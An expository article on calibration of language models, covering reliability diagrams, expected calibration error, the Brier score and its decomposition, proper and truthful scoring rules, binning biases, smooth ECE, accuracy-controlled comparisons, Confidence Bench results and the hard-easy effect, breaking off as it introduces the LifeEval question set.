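# Calibration of AI Systems: Stated Confidence, Observed Frequency, and the Limits Set by Reference Class and Time

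## What it means for stated confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecasts turn out to be true. The forecaster may be a person, a statistical formula or an AI system. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gives 90% confidence for each answer. If 90 are right, the model is calibrated on those questions. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident. If 99 are right, it is underconfident, which is also a fault because a user who takes the number at face value will spend time checking answers that rarely need it.

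Most systems give different confidence to different answers, so the definition works level by level. Collect all the answers with a stated confidence of *p*, count the share that is correct, and compare that share with *p*. In symbols, a system is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

for every value of *p* that it uses. (The bar means "given that".) Matching averages are not enough. A model might give 90% confidence on 50 questions and get 40 right, then give 70% on another 50 and also get 40 right. Its average confidence is 80% and so is its accuracy, but both numbers mislead, since the share of right answers was 80% each time.

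A calibrated number is useful because people can act on it directly. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates this with the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, in arbitrary units, and going without it on a wet day means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10%. Someone who has only a fairly crude forecast should follow the same rule, provided the forecast is calibrated.

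The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed what is now called the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome. The same paper groups 85 forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with how often rain fell. The probabilities and frequencies were related, though Brier thought the forecaster should adjust the scale. The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), put the definition in the form still in use: of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 30%, 30% happen in the long run. American meteorologists routinely issued such probabilities by then, and Dawid cites work by Murphy and Winkler showing that the experienced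 ones were, on the whole, well calibrated.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and a calibrated system can have low accuracy. For example, a model that gets three in ten answers right and states 30% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated.

Current models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found a mean stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. A model could trivially close that gap by stating 79% confidence on every question. Its calibration error would be zero because 79% of its answers would be right, but the stated confidence wouldn't help users tell which answers to trust.

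The constant model lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Another model could also get 79 questions out of 100 right, but give 95% confidence on 80 questions and get 76 of those right, and give 15% on the other 20 and get 3 right. It would be as accurate and as well calibrated as the constant model. But a user with time to check 20 answers could check the 20 low-confidence ones and catch 17 of the 21 mistakes. With the constant model, the user would have to pick 20 answers at random and would catch about four mistakes.

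Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The constant model scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can be high even when calibration is poor. Halving every confidence the discriminating model gives leaves its AUROC unchanged, although answers rated 47.5% are now right 95% of the time. Anyone with a record of past answers can correct for this by learning to read 47.5% as 95%. Relabeling can't improve the constant model's AUROC, because that model gives every answer the same confidence.

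Dawid remarks that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, but that this does not make the forecasts good. Brier illustrated the problem with ten forecasts, where rain fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another would do best to write 30% every time. Those forecasts would have received a penalty of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for the forecaster's actual, varied forecasts.

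Language models come uncomfortably close to the constant case. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its replies. The numbers still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same bunching in three smaller models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and both right and wrong answers clustered at high values.

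### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A weather forecaster issues one probability of rain, but at least three methods can produce a confidence number for a language model's answer, and the numbers can differ.

One is to read it from the model's token probabilities. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" serves as the confidence in answer B. For a longer answer the probabilities multiply:

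$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid q, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

Here *q* is the question, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the *n* tokens of the answer, and each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Long answers have tiny products, so researchers often take the *n*-th root to compare answers of different lengths. A deeper difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in different ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the capital of France, which a model can give as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The probability of any one wording is lower than the model's probability of giving Paris as the answer, and it is unclear how to calculate the second from the first.

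Another way is simply to ask. The user or researcher prompts the model to write a number, or a phrase such as "fairly confident", next to its answer. This is called verbalized confidence. It works on almost any task and needs no access to the model's internals. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, it is also closer to what people rely on in practice, since they see the text and never the probabilities behind it. (They add hedging and refusals to answer, which readers also take as signs of doubt.)

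The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks each token, and measure how far the answers agree. If seven replies out of ten amount to Paris, two to Rome and one to Berlin, the confidence in Paris is 70%. Replies are grouped by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer count together, but the method requires generating ten answers instead of one. Nakkiran and colleagues used a strong language model to do the grouping. They found that base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on predicting text, were reliably well calibrated on this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Versions trained further to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

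These three methods do not seem to measure the same underlying quantity. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared them on five small models from the Qwen2.5 family. Verbalized confidence was almost uncorrelated with agreement among samples, and with a third signal taken from the models' internal activations (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 would mean identical ordering). The paper then compared the signals on 842 questions after recalibration, which adjusts confidence to match frequencies observed on a separate sample. Verbalized confidence looked better calibrated than agreement among samples, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 4 percentage points against 7, but it did only half as well at sorting the questions into likelier and less likely successes. The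 models were right on 28% of these questions, and most of the verbalized confidences were near that figure, much as in the constant example.

The language of the question can also affect which signal is better calibrated. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), verbalized confidence and token probability did about equally well on a multiple-choice test in English. On the same test in African languages, the average gap was 56 points for verbalized confidence and 43 for token probability.

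### What a calibration claim has to name

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figure in any. A claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the system, the way of asking for confidence, the rule for what counts as correct, the set of cases and the period, because changing any of these can change whether the claim is true.

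A claim about a system's calibration needs to name the exact version, because versions that share a name, such as Gemma 3, can differ greatly in calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the ones chatbot users interact with. For the smaller of the two Gemma 3 models tested, tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy from 49% to 58% and the average calibration gap from 6 points to 42.

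The prompt can change a model's measured confidence in an answer even when the answer stays fixed. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five models had already given to four sets of questions and measured the token probability of each answer after two different prompts. The mean probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for the model's confidence. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set by the first measurement, and overconfident in all 20 by the second.

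Verbalized confidence is no steadier. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 26.8% of those cases. The highest correlation between any two of the formats was 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that verbal ratings averaged 27 points higher when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the identical answer as the user's.

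Correctness is easy to judge for multiple-choice questions, but for free text, someone has to decide whether "the French capital, Paris" matches an answer key that has only "Paris". When Kim and Kang switched from a lenient rule, which accepts an answer that contains the reference or is contained in it, to exact match, measured accuracy fell by about 11 points on average. The models and their stated confidences had not changed, so overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) grew by the same amount. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 graded answers with an automated judge, often another language model. Only 14 of those 61 had checked the judge against human graders.

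Calibration also depends on the set of cases, because the probability in the definition is a frequency, which has to be counted over some set. The 88% and 79% that Michael and colleagues report are averages over their particular mixture of questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, but nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and school reading comprehension. With more trivia and fewer puzzles, the gap between the two averages would have been smaller. A user's question belongs to many possible sets with different frequencies, which is known as the reference class problem.

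The period matters because a calibration figure describes only the cases that came up between two dates. Afterwards, users ask different questions, and some right answers change, such as the name of a country's president. Statisticians call both kinds of change drift. The developer may also replace the model but keep the product name.

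## How the gap between confidence and accuracy is measured

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and writes a probability next to each answer. To keep the arithmetic short, let it use only three values, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. A grader marks the answers, with this result:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 500 | 460 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
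| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Of this model's three points, the one at 0.95 is just below the diagonal, the one at 0.80 is 0.10 below it, and the one at 0.60 is further below. The model is therefore overconfident at every level, and most overconfident at 0.60, its lowest stated confidence. Good diagrams also show how many answers each point represents. Here, half of the answers belong to the point at 0.95.

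Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the reliability diagram to tables that meteorologists compiled around 1920, which later authors turned into plots. OpenAI included a reliability diagram in its 2023 report on GPT-4.

### Expected calibration error and overconfidence

A diagram is hard to put in a results table, so researchers usually boil it down to the expected calibration error, or ECE. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) describes it as by far the most common measure of calibration. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

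$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|f_k - c_k|$$

Here *c* is the stated confidence at level *k*, *f* the observed frequency there, *n* the number of answers at that level and *N* the total. For the example,

$$0.5 \times 0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.075$$

Overconfidence is simpler to compute. It is the mean stated confidence minus the accuracy, or 0.835 − 0.76, which is also 0.075. The two figures are equal only because all three points lie on the same side of the diagonal.

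If only one row changed, so that 150 of the 200 answers at 0.60 were right, the gap at that level would still be 0.15, but the model would be underconfident there. Its ECE would stay at 0.075, while its overconfidence would drop to 0.015 because the errors partly cancel. If the model were underconfident by the original amounts at all three levels, ECE would again be 0.075 and overconfidence would be −0.075. ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether to adjust the model's stated confidence up or down, and the overconfidence figure can hide large errors in opposite directions. Both are worth reporting, though neither reveals errors that cancel between groups of cases at the same confidence level.

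### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score works answer by answer. A right answer at 0.95 costs (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and a wrong one costs 0.95² = 0.9025. Summed over the 1,000 answers in the original table and divided by 1,000, the penalties come to 0.15725. (This is the modern form of the score. Brier's own version also adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every value, so the 0.42 and 0.19 in his rain example would be 0.21 and about 0.10 on this scale.)

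In 1973 the meteorologist Murphy showed that the score splits into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{f})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{f}(1-\bar{f})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where *f* with a bar is the overall accuracy, 0.76 in the example.

- Reliability is the calibration term, an average of squared gaps. Despite its name, lower is better. The example gives 0.00795.
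- Resolution measures how far the frequencies at the different levels lie from the overall accuracy. It is a form of discrimination, and higher is better. The frequencies 0.92, 0.70 and 0.45 give 0.0331.
- Uncertainty depends only on the accuracy. It is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824, which is what a model would score by stating 0.76 every time.

The sum is 0.00795 − 0.0331 + 0.1824 = 0.15725, as before. Miscalibration accounts for only about 5% of that. Relabeling the three levels as 0.92, 0.70 and 0.45 would reduce the reliability term to zero but lower the Brier score only to 0.149. The Brier score therefore measures more than calibration, although papers often use it as a measure of calibration alone. It also barely changes when a forecast moves from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which makes it a weak test on rare events.

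A constant model that states 0.76 every time has a better ECE than the model in the table but a worse Brier score. ECE and the Brier score also ranked confidence signals differently on the 842 questions Ghosh and colleagues used to compare them. Verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score, 0.171 compared with 0.147 for agreement among samples. It was only 0.006 better than sample agreement on reliability but 0.032 worse on resolution.

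### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score has this property. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has probability *q* of being right and reports *p*. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for honestly reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

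Some plausible scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. One such rule penalizes the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, rather than its square. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1. To minimize the expected penalty, a forecaster would round every belief above one half up to 1.

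ECE isn't proper either. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each event has a different true probability between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports these probabilities exactly never uses the same number twice, so each confidence level contains only one event. The observed frequency at each level is therefore 0 or 1, and the gap between confidence and frequency is at least a third. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks toward zero as events accumulate.

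Grouping similar forecasts lowers the calibration error measured for an honest forecaster, but an incentive to misreport remains. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing each forecast with the average of all the forecasts never raises the calibration error, whatever the outcomes. In the altered example, where the model was underconfident at 0.60, writing 0.835 next to every answer would cut the ECE from 0.075 to 0.015, but would remove all discrimination between right and wrong answers. A developer who trains a model to lower its ECE, or picks the version with the lowest ECE, pushes in the same direction, even if the model has no intent to game the measure.

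A forecaster who sees outcomes one at a time can also offset earlier calibration errors by misreporting later forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a sequence in three blocks, with even odds in the first, certain failures in the second and certain successes in the third. Suppose each block has 100 events, and 55 of the even-odds events happen. An honest forecaster's 50% forecasts have then come true 55% of the time. The forecaster can bring that rate to 55 out of 110, and finish with an ECE of exactly zero, by also forecasting 50% for ten of the certain failures. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues surveyed the measures then in use for such sequences in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) and found all of them far from truthful, their term for proper.

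Squared error is truthful, but it does not go to zero for a calibrated forecaster, as the relabeled example's score of 0.149 shows. Hartline and colleagues wanted a measure that is truthful and does go to zero. Their measure splits the forecasts into those below and above a cut-off between 0 and 1. On each side, it subtracts the number of successes from the sum of the forecasts and squares the result. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages over all possible cut-offs. The original example scores 0.0048, whose square root, 0.069, is close to the ECE. Chance still adds to the expected score, but it adds the same amount whatever the forecaster reports, so misreporting can't reduce it. The proof covers forecasts made in one batch. For forecasts made in sequence, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that no measure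 can be exactly truthful and still separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, though approximate versions exist.

### Bins, small samples and round numbers

The example has only three confidence levels, but token probabilities almost never repeat, so researchers sort answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020), the usual choice is 15 bins of equal width. The model doesn't determine that number, and the measured gap can depend on it.

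Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel. Putting all 1,000 answers of the altered example in one bin lowers its ECE from 0.075 to 0.015. Ghosh and colleagues reported results with both 10 and 15 bins. With 10 bins, verbalized confidence and the signal from the models' internal activations were practically tied, at 0.033 and 0.034. With 15 bins, the figures were 0.037 and 0.050.

Gopalan and Hu give an extreme case. Half of a set of statements are true, and a model assigns 0.5 to all of them, which is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence then shifts to 0.501 for the true statements and 0.499 for the false ones, a change far too small for any user to notice. Without bins, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, because everything at 0.501 is true and everything at 0.499 is false. With an even number of equal-width bins, such as 14, a boundary falls at 0.5 and the ECE is again 0.499, but with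 an odd number, such as 15, both values land in the middle bin and the ECE stays at 0.

Narrow bins have a different problem, which is that each contains few answers. If a bin has *n* answers and a frequency of *f*, the standard error of that frequency (its typical distance from the value a very large sample would give) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

The standard errors for the three levels in the table are 0.012, 0.026 and 0.035. The gaps of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.15 are about 2.5 to 4.3 times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, in the same proportions, the standard error at 0.95 would be 0.038, and chance could easily explain the gap of 0.03.

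Such chance deviations add up in the ECE instead of canceling out, because a gap counts as positive whether the observed frequency is too high or too low. Suppose the model in the example were perfectly calibrated, with true frequencies of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. Its ECE would still average about 0.015 on 1,000 questions and nearly 0.05 on 100. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) makes the same point in general terms and adds that the overestimate can differ between models, so it can distort rankings as well as scores.

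Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulation. They generated confidence scores with the same distribution as those of an image classifier, drew the outcomes so that the scores were perfectly calibrated, and computed the ECE a million times on samples of 200. The ECE was systematically too high. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which are the ones a developer hopes to recognize. For a miscalibrated model, the ECE can be too high or too low, because cancellation within bins lowers it and chance variation raises it.

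They recommend bins with equal numbers of answers, which had lower bias than bins of equal width, and two corrected estimates. The first subtracts an estimate of the bias from each bin. The second keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a dip is probably noise. The choice of measure can change practical decisions. For ten image classifiers, they checked whether each measure would select the best of three recalibration methods. The usual ECE selected the best method for three classifiers, and the second corrected estimate did for seven.

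Binning is less reliable when verbalized confidence bunches at a few round numbers, because most bins are then sparse or empty, as Dai and Wang point out. GPT-5.2 stated exactly 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those, so this one value contributes a large part of its ECE. The most common value for both Llama 4 models was 90, which lies on a boundary in a ten-bin scheme. The software therefore groups over a third of the answers either with those at 95 and 100 or with those in the 80s, depending on which bin it assigns 90 to.

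*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) plots reliability diagrams for eight languages. Those for German, Hindi and Chinese have jagged U shapes that suggest severe miscalibration at moderate confidence, but the paper attributes most of this to bins with very few answers. Changing the scale on which models state their confidence may help a little. In Dai and Wang's tests, all seven models separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100, after adjustment for task difficulty.

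### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran's repair is to do away with the bins. Their smooth ECE, or smECE, compares confidence with outcomes around every point on the scale, and gives nearby answers more weight than distant ones:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

The variable *t* ranges over confidence levels from 0 to 1. For each answer *i*, *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *K* is a bell-shaped weight of width σ, centered on the stated confidence and reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. Errors in opposite directions cancel if they occur at nearby confidence levels; otherwise they count separately.

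A wider bell lets more gaps of opposite sign cancel, so the error falls as the width σ grows. The width is set to the value of σ that equals the resulting error, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it and the amount of smoothing scales with the size of the error. In the original table, all the gaps have the same sign, so none cancel and smECE is 0.075 at any width. For the statements nudged to 0.499 and 0.501, smECE is about 0.02, while the unbinned ECE was 0.499.

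The stated confidences can be made perfectly calibrated by changing them, on average, by no more than smECE plus σ. A small smECE therefore guarantees that the system is close to a calibrated one. Gopalan and Hu's example shows that a system can be close to calibrated even when its ECE is large.

Nakkiran and colleagues fixed σ at 0.05 in their language model experiments instead of using the automatic width. This kept the results comparable with earlier work that used bins of width 0.05, but gave a somewhat weaker guarantee. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also lists a different measure with the same name, which smooths the outcomes instead of the errors and uses a width of 0.01, so a published "smooth ECE" needs its definition next to it. Smoothing also can't supply missing data. If a model's stated confidence is 100 on two thirds of the questions,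 there will be little data on its calibration at 60, with or without bins.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

Suppose two models both state 0.9 on every question, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. Their ECEs are 0.3 and 0.1, and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. The more accurate model scores better on both measures, although the two state confidence identically. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of this kind have made large models look better calibrated than they are. In the paper's data, the more accurate model's ECE advantage tended to be larger when the accuracy gap between the two models was larger (the correlation between the differences in accuracy and ECE was −0.67).

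Their remedy is ACE, short for accuracy-controlled evaluation, which compares two models in three ways:

- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Accuracy is then equal by construction. A median of 78% of questions survived this filter.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but reweights one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring a model from 80% down to 60%, each right answer counts as 0.75 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.
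- Candidate-aligned comparison has both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of their own and the other's.

The researchers compared small models with large ones from the same family (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS), and reasoning modes with non-reasoning or low-effort modes of the same model. They used five question sets and measured confidence in three ways: the model's stated confidence, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and the probability of the token for "true" when the model judges its own answer.

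On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was right 41% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.328 for verbalized confidence. The 72-billion version was right 72% of the time and had a lower ECE of 0.206, but this rose to 0.400 when its results were reweighted to match the smaller model's 41% accuracy. On the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated. When both rated the same pool of answers, the larger model had the lower ECE, at 0.186 compared with 0.284.

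Across 120 combinations of model pair, question set and confidence method, the model with the better ECE changed under at least one of the three comparisons in 86. That count overstates how often rankings are unreliable, because each result had three chances to flip and some of the differences were tiny. Yang and colleagues also counted only the reversals in which both the raw and the adjusted difference were statistically distinguishable from zero, and that still left a large share of unreliable rankings, with 31 of the 120 (26%) for ECE and 45 (38%) for the Brier score.

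It is less clear that a calibration measure should remove the effect of accuracy. A model that states 0.9 and is right 60% of the time is worse calibrated than one that states 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. Reweighting can also make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If the confidence levels in the example are relabeled as 0.92, 0.70 and 0.45, the ECE is zero, but reweighting the answers to an accuracy of 50% raises it to 0.21. The ECE rises because the reweighted data contain a mixture of right and wrong answers that the model never produced.

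Which comparison to use depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's stated confidence for a given kind of question needs the raw calibration error. ACE is relevant to the broader claim that larger or reasoning models are better at recognizing their own mistakes, and it gives good reason to doubt a lower ECE alone as evidence for that claim.

### Confidence Bench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on verbalized confidence. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories, and kept them private so that they couldn't leak into training data. The categories were spatial reasoning, high-precision arithmetic, word lookup (such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter novel) and questions about facts that a model has no way of knowing, like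 the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each question had four options. The researchers prompted each model for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess. They ran every model on the set three times. They scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, since dropping refusals would have favored models that decline the hardest questions. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

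The table shows selected results. Its last column is the uncertainty term from Murphy's decomposition, which is the Brier score each system would have received if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
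| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 is ranked first on the Brier score, but the two models' scores are equal to three decimals, and the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Other figures support the finding better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came sixth among the models on ECE, and its smooth ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its higher accuracy also lowered its Brier score, which helped it, by making the uncertainty term smaller. Compared with stating a constant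 confidence, its stated confidences improved the Brier score by 0.040, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 improved it by 0.079.

Comparing models with similar accuracy avoids the problem that Yang and colleagues raise. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were within two percentage points of each other in accuracy and neither refused any questions, but Opus 4.5's ECE was twice as high, a difference that accuracy can't explain.

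Differences among the best scores are harder to interpret. On 200 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that used the three confidence levels in the worked example would still average an ECE of about 0.03, and one that used more levels would average a higher ECE. The human's 0.053 and the best models' scores of just under 0.07 are not far above that baseline. The human result also comes from a single person.

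ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25%, which earns a Brier score of 0.1875. This sounds more damning than it is. A model that is right half the time and honestly states 50% scores 0.25, and so loses to the guesser, because the Brier score is lenient toward forecasters who are reliably wrong and know it. A fairer baseline is the constant in the last column. Of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat it and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell slightly short, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so by a wide margin. That model's confidences were nearly all either close to 25% or above 80%, and its reliability curve was almost flat, so a high number from it was hardly better news than a low one.

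Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models typically stated 25% confidence, as the prompt suggested for a guess, but they were underconfident because they guessed right more often than that. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word lookup, was slightly underconfident on these questions.

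## Why calibration on one set of questions does not carry over to another

Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79% across eleven models and six question sets, but few of the individual results are close to these averages. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points for five of the models on four of the sets, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

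| | LSAT logic puzzles | True/false trivia | Science trivia | SAT reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +55 (34%) | +17 (69%) | +3 (91%) | +2 (84%) |
| GPT-4o | +50 (36%) | +8 (85%) | −5 (97%) | −14 (93%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +26 (45%) | +8 (84%) | −5 (97%) | −16 (99%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1 (97%) | +14 (85%) | −2 (98%) | −6 (99%) |
| o3 | −15 (97%) | −3 (86%) | −15 (98%) | −22 (98%) |

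GPT-4o's stated confidence is too low on the reading questions but 50 points too high on the logic puzzles, so testing it only on the reading questions would miss its overconfidence on the puzzles. The puzzles don't make every model overconfident, since o3 solved nearly all of them and was underconfident. Calibration seems to depend on how hard a set is for the particular model. The four lowest accuracies in the table go with the four largest overconfidence figures, in the same order.

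### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists documented this pattern in people in the 1970s and named it the hard-easy effect: people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Some explanations appeal to motives, such as a wish to look competent. Michael and colleagues prefer a statistical one, in which confidence simply responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose that, across question sets, mean confidence follows accuracy along a line:

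$$\text{confidence} = a + b \times \text{accuracy}, \qquad 0 < b < 1$$

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

$$\text{overconfidence} = a - (1-b) \times \text{accuracy}$$

Overconfidence therefore falls as questions get easier, and turns negative once accuracy exceeds *a*/(1 − *b*).

Even a model that judges difficulty as well as it can may be calibrated on one mixture of questions and miscalibrated on another. Suppose half of the questions a model usually meets are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model correctly identifies each kind 80% of the time. It will be right on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the questions that look easy, and on 58% of those that look hard. If it states 82% and 58%, it is perfectly calibrated on its usual mixture. On a test made up entirely of hard questions, a fifth will look easy, so its mean confidence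 will be about 63%, while its accuracy is 50%. On a test of only easy questions, it will be underconfident by the same 13 points. The model itself has not changed, and more honest reporting would not have prevented these errors, because its calibration depended on the mixture of questions as well as on the model.

Part of the effect can also be an artifact of the analysis. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a question set on which a model does badly by chance will show both low accuracy and high overconfidence. To rule this out, researchers have to measure difficulty independently of the model's own results.

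### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built a question set called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks for a guess at the age of death. The model also states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, one question asks for a guess for an American man who has reached 25, and for the chance that the guess is within five years.

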